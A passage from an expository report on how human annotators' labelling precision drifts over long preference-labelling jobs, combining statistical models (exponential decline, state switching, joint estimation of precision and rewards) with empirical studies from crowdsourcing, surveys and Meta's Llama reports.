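So far each annotator has had a single β or η for the whole job. A model of effort drift lets that parameter vary with t, the number of labels the annotator has completed. How the parameter changes with t depends on why effort changes.

**Gradual decline.** The simplest curve falls quickly at first and then levels off:

β_t = β_low + (β_start − β_low)e^(−kt)

With β_start = 1, β_low = 0.4 and k = 0.005, an annotator's β falls to 0.7 after 139 labels, halfway to its lower limit, and to 0.45 after 500. This gradual decline suits fatigue and fading interest.

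A workforce's average can also follow this curve when each person stops working carefully all at once, as in the example of annotators who learn how rarely the company checks. If every attentive annotator has a chance k of giving up before each label, the share still attentive after t labels is (1 − k)^t, which is almost exactly e^(−kt) for small k.

**Switching between states.** An annotator may instead alternate between an attentive state and an inattentive one:

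β_t = β_high when attentive, β_low when inattentive

Before each label, an attentive annotator becomes inattentive with probability u, and an inattentive one recovers with probability v. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, "hidden" because they see only the labels and have to infer the annotator's state. With u = 0.01 and v = 0.02, attentive stretches last an average of 100 labels and inattentive ones an average of 50, so the annotator is attentive two-thirds of the time.

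If this labeller guessed whenever they were inattentive, the standard attention-rate model would describe them with η = 0.67, but would treat their attention on each item as independent of the others. Under that model, the probability that an inattentive label is followed by another is 33%. In the switching model it is 98%, so inattentive labels come in long runs.

A switching model suits disengagement, in which an annotator's attention lapses and returns. With v = 0, the annotator never recovers, which fits someone who has learned that the company rarely checks their work. Some experimental evidence supports switching in simpler tasks. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* analysed choices by mice and humans and found strategies that lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, often with several switches in a session. A trial in such an experiment usually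 takes seconds, while a preference label can take minutes, so the same number of labels would cover a much longer period.

**Improvement, then decline.** Annotators get better with practice before they tire or lose interest. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, built a model of this for crowd workers who classify images and other items. For ordinary workers, attention on task number i follows the shape of a Poisson distribution,

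attention_i ∝ m^i e^(−m) / i!

which rises until about task m and then falls. The value of m differs between workers, and the quality of their labels is proportional to their attention.

The general idea is sensible, but this particular curve is far too steep for long jobs. If a worker's attention peaked at task 100, the formula would leave them with less than 2% of it by task 130. A more flexible version multiplies a practice effect by a decline:

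β_t = β_max(1 − de^(−at))e^(−kt)

With β_max = 1, d = 0.5, a = 0.05 and k = 0.001, the annotator starts at β = 0.5, peaks at 0.92 around label 65 and falls to 0.61 by label 500. A company that compared only the first ten labels with the last ten would conclude this annotator had improved.

**Dependence on the recent past.** The remaining approach makes no commitment to a cause. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, give each worker a hidden level of performance x_t, which depends on the level at the previous label:

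x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + ε_t

P(label t is correct) = σ(x_t)

Here φ describes how strongly performance carries over from one label to the next, c pushes performance up or down, and ε_t is a random shock. If φ is between −1 and 1, the worker settles around a long-run level of c/(1 − φ). For example, a worker who starts at x = 2 gets 88% of labels right. With φ = 0.98, c = 0.01 and no shocks, accuracy falls to 74% after 50 labels and 67% after 100, and approaches 62%. This is the same exponential decline as before, with φ in place of e^(−k). The time-series model adds shocks that fade slowly, so it suits lingering disturbances such as a bad night's sleep or a noisy afternoon. It is also useful when a company wants to track an annotator's performance without knowing what is wrong.

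Jung and colleagues tested the model on records from 63 crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. The model was generally better than a worker's accuracy to date at predicting whether the worker's next label would be correct. An earlier model in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) is the special case with c = 0 and φ = 1, where performance varies over time without tending back to a long-run level. Donmez and colleagues reported that their model could track an annotator's accuracy well without gold questions, but Jung and colleagues point out that all the evidence came from simulations.

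"Correct" has a clear meaning for a page's relevance, or at least an official answer exists. For preference labels, the equivalent is to apply the same equation to the logarithm of β, which keeps β positive:

log β_t = c + φ log β_(t−1) + ε_t

### What noise costs in information

Fisher information measures how much a company can learn about a reward gap from one noisy label. It describes how sensitive the label's probability is to the size of the gap. With n independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × information per label).

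Let p = σ(βΔ) be the chance of choosing A. If the annotator chooses A, the log-probability of that label changes with the gap at a rate of β(1 − p). If they choose B, the rate is −βp. Fisher information is the average of the squared rate:

p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

At a gap of 1, β²p(1 − p) is 0.197 for β = 1 and 0.059 for β = 0.5, so halving β means the company needs about 3.3 times as many labels for the same precision. The β² factor alone would require four times as many, but the noisier annotator's choices are closer to 50–50, which raises p(1 − p) a little.

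The attention rate has its own version. Working through the same steps gives an information of η²[s(1 − s)]² / [P(1 − P)], where s = σ(Δ) and P is the chance of choosing A after the coin flips. The table shows how many labels a company would need to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.2:

| Annotators | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 127 | 1,415 |
| Half precision (β = 0.5) | 426 | 952 |
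| Half attention (η = 0.5) | 612 | about 61,500 |

If half of the labels are coin flips and the gap is 1, the company needs 4.8 times as many labels as it would if none were. Twice as many would be enough if it could tell which labels were guesses and discard them.

At a gap of 4, halving the annotators' precision makes the gap easier to estimate. Careful annotators choose the better response 98% of the time at this gap and would do so almost as often at a gap of 5, so the company learns little about the size of the gap from their labels. Less precise annotators make enough mistakes for the company to estimate the gap from how often they occur. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 helps at gaps above about 3.3, but only if the company knows β and wants to measure the size of the gap. Careful labels are always preferable for finding out which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun similarly point out that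 pairs with nearly certain outcomes contribute little information to a reward model.

Random guesses have no such benefit. At a gap of 4, we can estimate the size of the gap from the careful annotator's rare mistakes, but errors from guessing obscure them.

By these numbers, less precise labels can also be good value. At a gap of 1, three or four labels with β = 0.5 are worth one careful label. If a quick label takes one minute and a careful one takes seven, quick labels are a cheaper way to estimate the gap until β falls to about a third. This holds only if the company pays for quick labels at the quick rate, which it won't do if it believes they are careful. The errors also have to be random. If quick readers favour longer answers, extra labels only make the company more confident in a wrong estimate of the gap.

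### Estimating precision and rewards together

A company rarely knows an annotator's β in advance, so it has to estimate β from the same labels it uses to estimate the rewards. Each estimate depends on the other, because the company judges annotators by the rewards but has to know whose choices are reliable to estimate those rewards. It can estimate both if several annotators' comparisons overlap. If nine people rank a set of responses in roughly the same order and the tenth person's choices bear no relation to that order, the tenth person's β is probably close to zero.

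Shejole and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. In outline:

1. Start with rough guesses for all the rewards and all the annotators' precisions.
2. Hold the rewards fixed and update each annotator's β.
3. Hold the precisions fixed and update the rewards, so that labels from annotators with β near zero have little influence.
4. Put the rewards back on a standard scale, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

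For step 2, let d_i be the current score of the response that the annotator chose in comparison i, minus the score of the one they rejected. It is positive when they chose the higher-scoring response. The update is

β = Σd_i / (2Σκ_i d_i²), where κ_i = tanh(βd_i/2) / (2βd_i)

with the previous β on the right-hand side, and κ_i = 1/4 if that was zero. The weights κ_i come from a mathematical device called Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which replaces the logistic curve with a quadratic at each step so that the best β has an exact formula.

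Suppose an annotator has labelled four pairs with a gap of 1 and picked the higher-scoring response in three. The d_i are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 2. Starting from β = 0, the first update gives 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. The next gives 1.08, and further updates settle at 1.10, which is correct because σ(1.10) = 0.75, the fraction of pairs in which the annotator picked the higher-scoring response. An annotator who did so in two pairs would get β = 0, and their labels would have no effect on the next reward update.

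Step 4 is necessary because the labels don't determine the scale. Shejole and colleagues set the average reward to zero and the root-mean-square reward to one, then adjust every β to match. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, finding someone's absolute precision requires a calibration task with known rewards. But the workshop paper *Relatively Rational* shows that when annotators share the same underlying preferences, their choices identify the ratios between their precisions without calibration data. A company could therefore learn that one annotator is twice as precise as another and still not know whether either is good.

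If β can be negative, reversing the sign of every β and every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The company then has to assume that most annotators prefer better responses to worse ones, which is usually safe.

With only one annotator, there is nobody to compare against, so the extra information must come from elsewhere. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) jointly estimates one person's preferences and the scale of their errors by using what is already known about that person's attitude to risk.

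Joint estimation produced small gains when Shejole and colleagues tested it on real judgements. On 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older, plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly by true age, and their method ordered 79.21% correctly. On 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read, the figures were 68.04% and 69.59%. The gain for faces was close to nothing, but the dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove bad workers, so there was less left to correct. When the researchers added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of the workforce, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while the methods that estimated each worker's β held up best.

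These experiments also provide a rough test of β against η. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that the researchers used for comparison, uses the same reversal formula as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, which is equivalent to an attention rate. It scored 79.17% on faces, slightly below Shejole and colleagues' method, and 70.02% on reading passages, slightly above it. The comparison isn't clean because the estimation procedures also differ, but neither description of carelessness has a clear advantage on real workers.

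Estimating a number for each person requires enough labels from each person. The workers averaged about 61 comparisons each on faces and 19 on passages, and in simulations Shejole and colleagues found that their method lost some of its advantage when data were sparse. A common remedy is to start from an expectation about the typical annotator. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand emotion, assumes beforehand that an annotator's reliability averages about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. An annotator's estimate stays near that value when there are few labels and can move away from it when there are many.

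Drift makes the shortage worse, because tracking it means splitting up each annotator's labels. Shejole and colleagues give each worker one β for the whole job. To track changes, a company could divide each annotator's labels into blocks of 100 and estimate β separately in each. With reward gaps of 1, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.2, even if the company knew the rewards exactly. A fall from β = 1 to β = 0.5 between two blocks would then be only 1.6 standard errors of the difference, which chance could easily produce. With gaps of 2, it would be 2.6. To detect a halving of precision in one annotator, a company would need several hundred labels or a good supply of easy pairs. The smooth curves above help if their shape is roughly right, because they use all of an annotator's labels to estimate two or three numbers.

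### Are people really logistic choosers?

People don't literally choose by adding Gumbel noise to scores and picking the larger number. A more specific criticism of the model is that their choices often don't fit it either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to preference cycles, which arise because a different quality stands out in each comparison. For example, an annotator might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for tone. No set of scores can make all three choices more likely than not, whatever the value of β.

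A single noise level per person is also unrealistic. As Liu, Shi and Sun note, the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. A nurse might have a high β on medical questions and a low one on Python code. Joint estimation can also be unfair to annotators with minority tastes. If most of the workforce prefers gentle answers, a careful annotator who prefers blunt ones will often choose the response with the lower estimated reward. The algorithm will give this person a low β and discount their labels, just as it would for a spammer.

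Defenders of the model reply that it gets the most important thing right, which is that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues this while conceding that the model misses some nuances of human decisions. Sun and colleagues go further, arguing that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to train a language model. For that, the chance of a correct choice must increase with the gap in value between the responses, but the curve doesn't have to be logistic.

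Researchers can also use more than one noise level. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which β depends on the type of prompt or the annotator's background, so the nurse can have two values of β. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary between responses. Comparisons alone can't separate the responses' rewards from their noise, so it also needs extra information about individual responses.

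I think this is a good defence of using the model to train a chatbot, but a weaker one of using it to measure effort. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, observe that when real choices violate the Bradley–Terry model, it is unclear what the fitted scores represent. The same problem affects β. For example, if an annotator flips a coin on half of all pairs, a company that fits β to their labels gets 0.47 on pairs with a gap of 1 and 0.26 on pairs with a gap of 4. If the company sent harder pairs in the first week and easier ones in the second, the annotator's fitted β would fall by almost half even though their behaviour hadn't changed. The ranking of responses could still be right in both weeks, but the apparent drift would come entirely from fitting the wrong curve.

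## What studies find when they follow annotators over time

Researchers who follow the same people through a long labelling job usually find that most of them work about as well at the end as at the start. But agreement in one small team fell steeply over ten weeks, and in larger groups a few individuals get much worse. Almost nobody has tracked preference labels for language models this way, so most of the evidence comes from people who label images or tweets, or answer surveys.

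### A steep fall among three students

The Setswana sentiment study found the largest decline. Abdulmumin and colleagues had three students, all native speakers, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements. All three then labelled the same seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks.

Agreement (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The version of κ used sets chance agreement at one in five for five labels, so any two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches, when κ dropped from 0.82 to 0.64. Overall κ was 0.76, which is conventionally considered "excellent", so anyone who calculated only that figure would have missed the decline.

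Accumulated fatigue from labelling seems unlikely. At their typical pace of 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, each student spent only between 9 and 20 hours on the whole job over ten weeks. Abdulmumin and colleagues point instead to the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester, so the students may have had less attention to spare.

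The researchers also found signs of what they call autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 during practice to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the three students produced more runs of five or more. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. In the final dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. Even a careful annotator labelling tweets in random order with that mix would produce runs averaging 1.6. If a batch were 60% neutral and 33% negative, the average would be 1.9. The longer runs are therefore evidence of autopilot only if they exceed what each batch's mix of labels would produce.

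The students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on. Agreement also varied little with tweet length, with κ at about 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that the problem lay with the annotators rather than the tweets. However, they also say that indirect and ironic phrasing often makes it hard to tell negative tweets from neutral ones in Setswana, and comparing tweets by length wouldn't show whether later batches contained more irony.

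### Three labels within a minute

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. The agreement percentages in this table are calculated from κ, again with five labels.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ | Agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
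| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to shared context. Students who label a tweet at the same time probably have similar energy levels and a similar sense of the boundaries between labels, and no sessions in between have shifted their standards.

Another possibility is that the students did not judge those 901 tweets independently, though this is an inference from these numbers and not a finding of the study. The researchers report that each student worked independently and couldn't see the others' labels, but labelling software can't stop people from discussing a difficult tweet in person.

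Two features of the data point this way. First, it is hard to stay in step by accident. If one student took 10 seconds per tweet and another took 12, they would be a minute apart after 30 tweets. To label 901 tweets within a minute of each other, all three must have restarted together often or kept pace deliberately. Second, shared context should fade gradually. People who label a tweet half an hour apart have more in common than people who label it 12 hours apart, yet κ was 0.80 for both groups. The whole difference appears between "under a minute" and everything else, which is what we would expect if the students were conferring. (The group between 1 and 60 minutes is small, but 120 tweets are enough to distinguish 0.80 from 0.98.)

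If the students did confer, the decline over the seven batches was smaller than it looks. The average gap between first and last label was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days by the seventh. If two-thirds of the first batch had a κ of 0.98 because the students labelled together, and the rest had 0.80, the whole batch would have a κ of 0.92, which is what the researchers measured. Independent agreement would then have fallen from about 0.80 to 0.60, which is still a substantial decline. The other 12 points of the measured 32-point drop would come from the students no longer working side by side.

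Comparing tweets labelled quickly with those labelled slowly in the same batch would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of the batch. Finding out whether the students conferred would require asking them or having them relabel some of the tweets alone.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, and suggest live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once. This would improve the labels if shared context is the explanation, but if conferring is, live sessions would raise κ while giving the company one joint opinion instead of three separate ones.

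### Millions of image labels with little change

The largest study found almost no decline in quality. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other workers' questions and answers were right. The descriptions took nine months to collect, and the question-writing and checking datasets took three months each.

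The researchers focused on workers who completed at least 100 tasks, each containing several annotations. They compared each worker's accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job, using the majority vote of other workers as the standard.

| Task | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
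| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individuals also changed little, by about three percentage points on average in either direction. The jobs were long, with the median person in the description group working about 23 hours and the busiest 1% of all describers averaging about 45 eight-hour days.

Agreement with the majority vote could stay high even if all the annotators became careless together. Hata and colleagues checked for this by sending 15,000 items to new voters six months later. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time.

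Accuracy doesn't fully measure effort, though, and the workers' writing became more repetitive. The share of two-word phrases that were unique within consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions, and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most people changed only slightly, but the researchers classed about 7% of describers and 2% of question writers as satisficers. These workers wrote generic sentences that were true of almost any image, so their colleagues marked them correct. In preference labelling, the equivalent would be a shortcut that usually passes checks, such as choosing the longer response. It would be harder to spot, because a choice of "A" or "B" contains no writing to check for repetition.

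Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers aim for the lowest quality an employer will accept. They recruited 1,134 people to judge whether short descriptions matched images. Each task had 58 questions, including three attention checks with known answers. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a strict threshold, which required 96% on recent attention checks, or a lenient one, which required 70%. Half of the workers in each group could see their score and the threshold.

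Workers who knew they needed a score of only 70% still averaged 93.6%, while those who knew they needed 96% averaged 95.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The strict threshold did affect who kept working. Of the 267 workers who could see it and completed at least one task, 200 stopped after their score fell below 96%. Under the visible lenient threshold, almost everyone who dropped below 70% carried on, and many brought their scores back up.

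This is evidence against a simple version of the moral hazard argument, in which people do only as much as they have to. The workers had a clear opportunity to put in less effort and didn't take it. But carelessness would have gained them very little. A task took about four minutes, or around four seconds per question, and four seconds is worth less than a cent at the study's rate of $6 an hour. Someone who skims a seven-minute comparison of two long responses saves far more time. The attention checks were also deliberately obvious (one paired "a very tall sailboat" with a woman in a white dress), so even a fairly inattentive worker could score well above 70%.

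Because of this stability, early performance helps predict later performance. For question writers with at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the overall average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points.

### Rare but severe declines

Average accuracy can hold steady while a few annotators get much worse. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for such annotators in CIFAR-10H, a public dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. They compared each worker's first 100 images with the last 100 and found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks by getting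 at least 75% right.

Nine people out of 2,571 is 0.35%, though the share is slightly higher among those who passed the attention checks. All 18 are 0.7%. Chance probably accounts for a few of them. If every worker had a constant accuracy of 95%, luck would produce about one fall this large in a group of this size, and less accurate workers would produce more. A count of the people who improved by over ten points would give a better idea of how many of the declines are real.

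Some workers' accuracy changed in ways that are hard to attribute to luck. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for around 20 images, barely better than guessing among ten categories, and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Mou and colleagues note that other workers remained accurate on the same images, so the images were not unusually hard.

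These records resemble different curves from the models of changing effort: permanent disengagement, a temporary switch between states, and improvement followed by decline. A gradual fall in β would fit the second worker's record poorly. That worker also passed nine of ten attention checks, which shows that a short lapse can easily fall between checks.

### Repeated choices in surveys

Economists have studied the question with choice experiments, which are closer to preference labelling. People choose repeatedly between options with different features, such as a slow, cheap road and a fast toll road. There is no correct answer, so researchers estimate choice precision (β, which economists call scale) at each position in the survey. A fall in precision means the features explain people's choices less well.

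For years, the standard evidence of fatigue was a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, who gave people up to 16 choices between two options and found that precision fell significantly as the survey went on. Daly later re-examined the question with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012), which analysed five travel surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Australia, with about 7,200 respondents in total. Each person made between 8 and 16 choices, and every survey randomised the order of the choices. Without randomising, precision could appear to fall just because the harder choices came last.

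Precision did not generally decline as people made more choices. In one of three samples from a survey about toll lanes in Atlanta, it rose by 23% between the first and eighth choices, which suggests people were learning. Among Sydney commuters, it was 34% higher at the sixteenth choice than at the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other samples, precision mostly fluctuated without a clear pattern.

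The main exception was a group of 1,725 Danish non-commuters, whose precision fell by 65% between the first choice and the second, then partly recovered. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to the first choice, where unusually many people had picked the option on the left. This made their choices easy to predict, and predictable choices count as precise in the model. A habit like picking the left option can therefore make people look careful at the start and less careful once they begin to read the options properly.

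Hess and colleagues suggest that Bradley and Daly found such a clear decline because the survey's design made it tedious. Each respondent saw pairs from a set of only nine options until the researchers could work out a full ranking, so the same options may have kept coming back. Hess and colleagues also review other experiments. Some found no change, and others found learning for the first six to ten choices, sometimes followed by fatigue. One found declining quality among people who answered online but not among those who answered by post.

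Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, asked whether different people follow different trends as they make repeated choices. They used a survey in which 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland each made 16 choices about paying to protect rare fish in a lake. When the researchers assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, precision was about 12% lower in the last four choices than in the previous four.

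The researchers then allowed for different patterns across respondents. About two-thirds of respondents had stable preferences and stable precision throughout. Around 17% changed what they valued, and around 17% changed how precisely they chose. Most of those whose preferences changed did so both early and late in the survey, which the researchers interpret as learning followed by fatigue.

The general fall in precision disappeared with this change of model. People whose precision changed were less random at the start than in the middle, and the estimate for the end was too uncertain to tell us much. Preferences changed more clearly late on. The people whose preferences changed became more sensitive to price, and the number of fish species they could save no longer had a detectable effect on their choices. This looks a lot like the shortcut in Sandorf's survey, where people who apparently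 chose by cost alone seemed more random than they were.

Campbell and colleagues chose where to divide the survey partly by which division best fitted the data, so another division would probably give different exact shares. The broader point seems sound, because the models that let people differ fitted far better than those that didn't.

### Little evidence on preference labels themselves

Very few studies follow preference labels for language models by time or position in a session. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) is one of the few to give direct figures. Fifteen professional annotators, split into three groups of five, compared pairs of responses, and each group recorded its preferences differently. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour for simple A-or-B choices, 0.06 for a five-point scale and 0.03 for a method with sliders that let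 annotators express uncertainty.

These numbers are weak evidence. Du doesn't define the quality score or say how long the sessions lasted, and with five people per group, one unusual annotator could change the result. The decline of 0.08 an hour for A-or-B choices also can't continue for long if quality means something like consistency. Annotators in that group repeated 73% of their choices after a week, so at that rate they would fall below the 50% expected from random choices in about three hours.

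Other studies of preference labels measure consistency without tracking how it changes as people work. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared two occasions, so it can't show whether people became less consistent during a session. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that inconsistencies were common in both. This doesn't show a decline, because a person can be inconsistent from the first label to the last, and two similar prompts may deserve different ratings.

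*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a small study of another matter of taste, shows what better evidence might look like. Two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, including whether they found them annoying. The items came in random order, with 80 hidden repeats for each person. One annotator gave the same label again on 61 of the repeats, and the other on 67. One annotator called 5.6% of the examples from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch.

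This annotator's labels changed between sessions, not during them. Fatigue should build up within a session, so a shift in what the annotator found annoying explains the pattern better. Comparing only the first and last labels would have shown the same rise, but not when it happened.

### Why the results differ

Short duration can't explain all the stable results. The surveys may have been too short to show a decline, since 16 choices take minutes and a preference annotator may work for months. But Hata and colleagues followed some people for the equivalent of weeks of full-time work and found hardly any decline, while the Setswana students declined over perhaps 20 hours of labelling.

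A more plausible explanation is that the studies differ in who stayed. Hata and colleagues' figures for long-term accuracy cover people who chose to do at least 100 tasks, a quarter of the describers and about 5% of the other two groups. People who disliked the work or did it badly could leave, and many did in the threshold experiment, where fewer than 10% of workers remained by the fiftieth task. The three students continued through all seven batches, including those that clashed with their deadlines. Freedom to leave may protect quality, because someone who stops as soon as they lose interest produces few bad labels. An annotator who needs the hours has more reason to continue anyway.

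Group size also affects how much individual decline changes a study's average results. Even if all 18 of the declining CIFAR-10H workers had lost 50 percentage points, average accuracy across the 2,571 workers would have fallen by only about a third of a point. But if one of the three Setswana students had started picking labels at random, in the usual proportions, for 70% of tweets, while the other two worked as before, average agreement between pairs would have fallen from 94% to about 68%. That is the whole decline the researchers observed. This may not be what happened, and runs of identical labels grew for two of the students.

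The average quality per worker can also differ from the quality of the dataset. In Hata and colleagues' data, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the tasks. If a few of those workers had declined, the average per worker would have changed little, even though a large share of the labels got worse. This is a particular risk for preference datasets from small teams, like the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2.

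Quality can decline more on some tasks than on others. A tired person can still easily see that a photograph shows a truck, but demanding work by skilled people may suffer more. Mou and colleagues, whose main aim is a system that sends work elsewhere when a person's accuracy drops, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, though they could have become more cautious rather than worse at telling healthy cases from cancer. Mou and colleagues also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each first draft with the version a senior colleague had reviewed. The drafts needed more changes as the day went on, but fewer again around midday. This partial recovery after a break, which became weaker towards the end of the week, is what we would expect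 if fatigue were the cause.

Comparing two long responses is probably more like reading a medical scan than labelling a photograph, so the image-labelling results may overstate how steady preference annotators are. But the radiologists worked full days under time pressure, while many annotators choose their own hours, so the radiologists' declines may not carry over to annotators either.

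## Telling reduced effort apart from harder comparisons and changed preferences

Suppose annotators choose the better response in 73% of pairs in the first week of a campaign and in 62% by the tenth. If the company assumes that every pair still has a reward gap of 1, it will conclude that the annotators' choice precision (β) has halved. But the chatbot that writes the responses has improved since the first week. If its two answers are now half as far apart in quality, equally careful annotators would also drop to 62%.

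### What choices can and cannot reveal

The formula σ(β × gap) depends only on the product of β and the gap. That product equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 73% gives a product of about 1, and 62% gives about 0.5. A product of 0.5 could come from a β of 0.5 and a gap of 1, a β of 1 and a gap of 0.5, or a β of 0.8 and a gap of 0.625.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, since all three explanations would fit even ten million labels equally well. The labels can show that the gap between responses is twice as large in one week-ten pair as in another, but not how week ten's gaps compare with week one's, unless something links the two weeks.

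A reward model trained on a weaker chatbot's responses can score the new responses on the old scale, but it may be inaccurate when comparing two good ones. If it predicts gaps of 1 and annotators choose the higher-scored response only 62% of the time, β could be lower, or the predicted gaps could be wrong. Companies collect new labels partly to correct such errors in the reward model.

### Comparisons that got harder

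*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early open chatbot, describes 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. As newer versions of the chatbot became available, Meta used them to write the responses. Over time, annotators rated far more pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and fewer "significantly better". Meta's explanation is that choosing between two equally good responses had become difficult.

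A shift toward harder comparisons can lower agreement substantially. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotator's choice on 79.1% of pairs rated "significantly better", 66.9% of those rated "better", 59.8% of "slightly better" and 54.5% of "negligibly better" or "unsure". In a hypothetical batch, the shares of pairs might change from 40% "significantly better", 30% "better", 20% "slightly better" and 10% "negligibly better" or "unsure" to 10%, 20%, 35% and 35%. Overall agreement would then fall from 69% to 61%, even if every annotator were as careful as before.

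Meta's explanation is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it because they come from the annotators whose effort is in question. Annotators who have stopped reading closely may also click "unsure" more often. Research on attention has a similar problem. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that people who miss more targets late in a task may see them as well as before but be less willing to report them.

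Other things changed over the 14 batches too. The weekly number of comparisons grew from 5,561 to 249,356 as Meta brought in more annotators, and Meta asked for harder prompts. The average dialogue with its response grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer texts are harder to compare, and skimming them saves an annotator more time. Difficulty can therefore rise together with low effort and partly cause it.

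*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same practice of making prompts more complex as the model improved. For training, Meta kept pairs where annotators had rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other and discarded pairs with similar responses. This removes close comparisons, but also some of the evidence of drift, since an annotator who is losing focus may give more "unsure" ratings, which are left out of the training data.

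### Precision or taste?

Choice modellers have a version of this problem, since people vary in both their tastes and how precisely they choose. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that the usual models cannot separate the two kinds of variation.

Suppose an annotator's choices imply a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on tone. Each weight is the annotator's precision multiplied by how much they care about that quality. If the weights later fall to 1 and 0.5, the annotator may have become half as precise, or may care half as much about both qualities. If they become 1 and 1, the ratio has changed. A change in taste could explain that, but so could reduced effort, because a skimming annotator might miss factual errors and still notice rudeness.

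Some researchers tried to separate precision from taste by letting each vary randomly across people. This gives an estimate of both, but Hess and Rose show that a model in which only tastes vary can reproduce the same choices if it lets the taste weights rise and fall together. When the model with both kinds of variation fits better, the reason may be its more flexible distributions rather than differences in precision.

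Their argument still allows two approaches. Analysts can model precision as depending on something they have measured, such as how many labels someone has completed, although an unmodelled change in taste could still distort the result. They can also use evidence other than choices. *Linking response quality to survey engagement* (Hess and Stathopoulos, 2013) did this with 368 British rail and bus commuters who each made ten choices between trips. It treated engagement as a hidden quantity that affects precision, time spent on the survey and people's answers about how well they understood the survey. The estimate of engagement therefore depends on survey time and those answers as well as on the choices.

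The researchers found a strong link between engagement and precision. They acknowledge that any differences in precision not reflected in the timings or survey answers may still end up in the estimates of taste.

### New instructions, new people and changed minds

Agreement can also fall because the company changes what it asks for. If it tells annotators in week six to stop rewarding long answers, their new labels will contradict many of the old ones. This drop should affect everyone at about the time the instructions change, whereas annotators who lose interest do so at different times. It should also occur mostly on pairs where the old and new instructions favour different responses.

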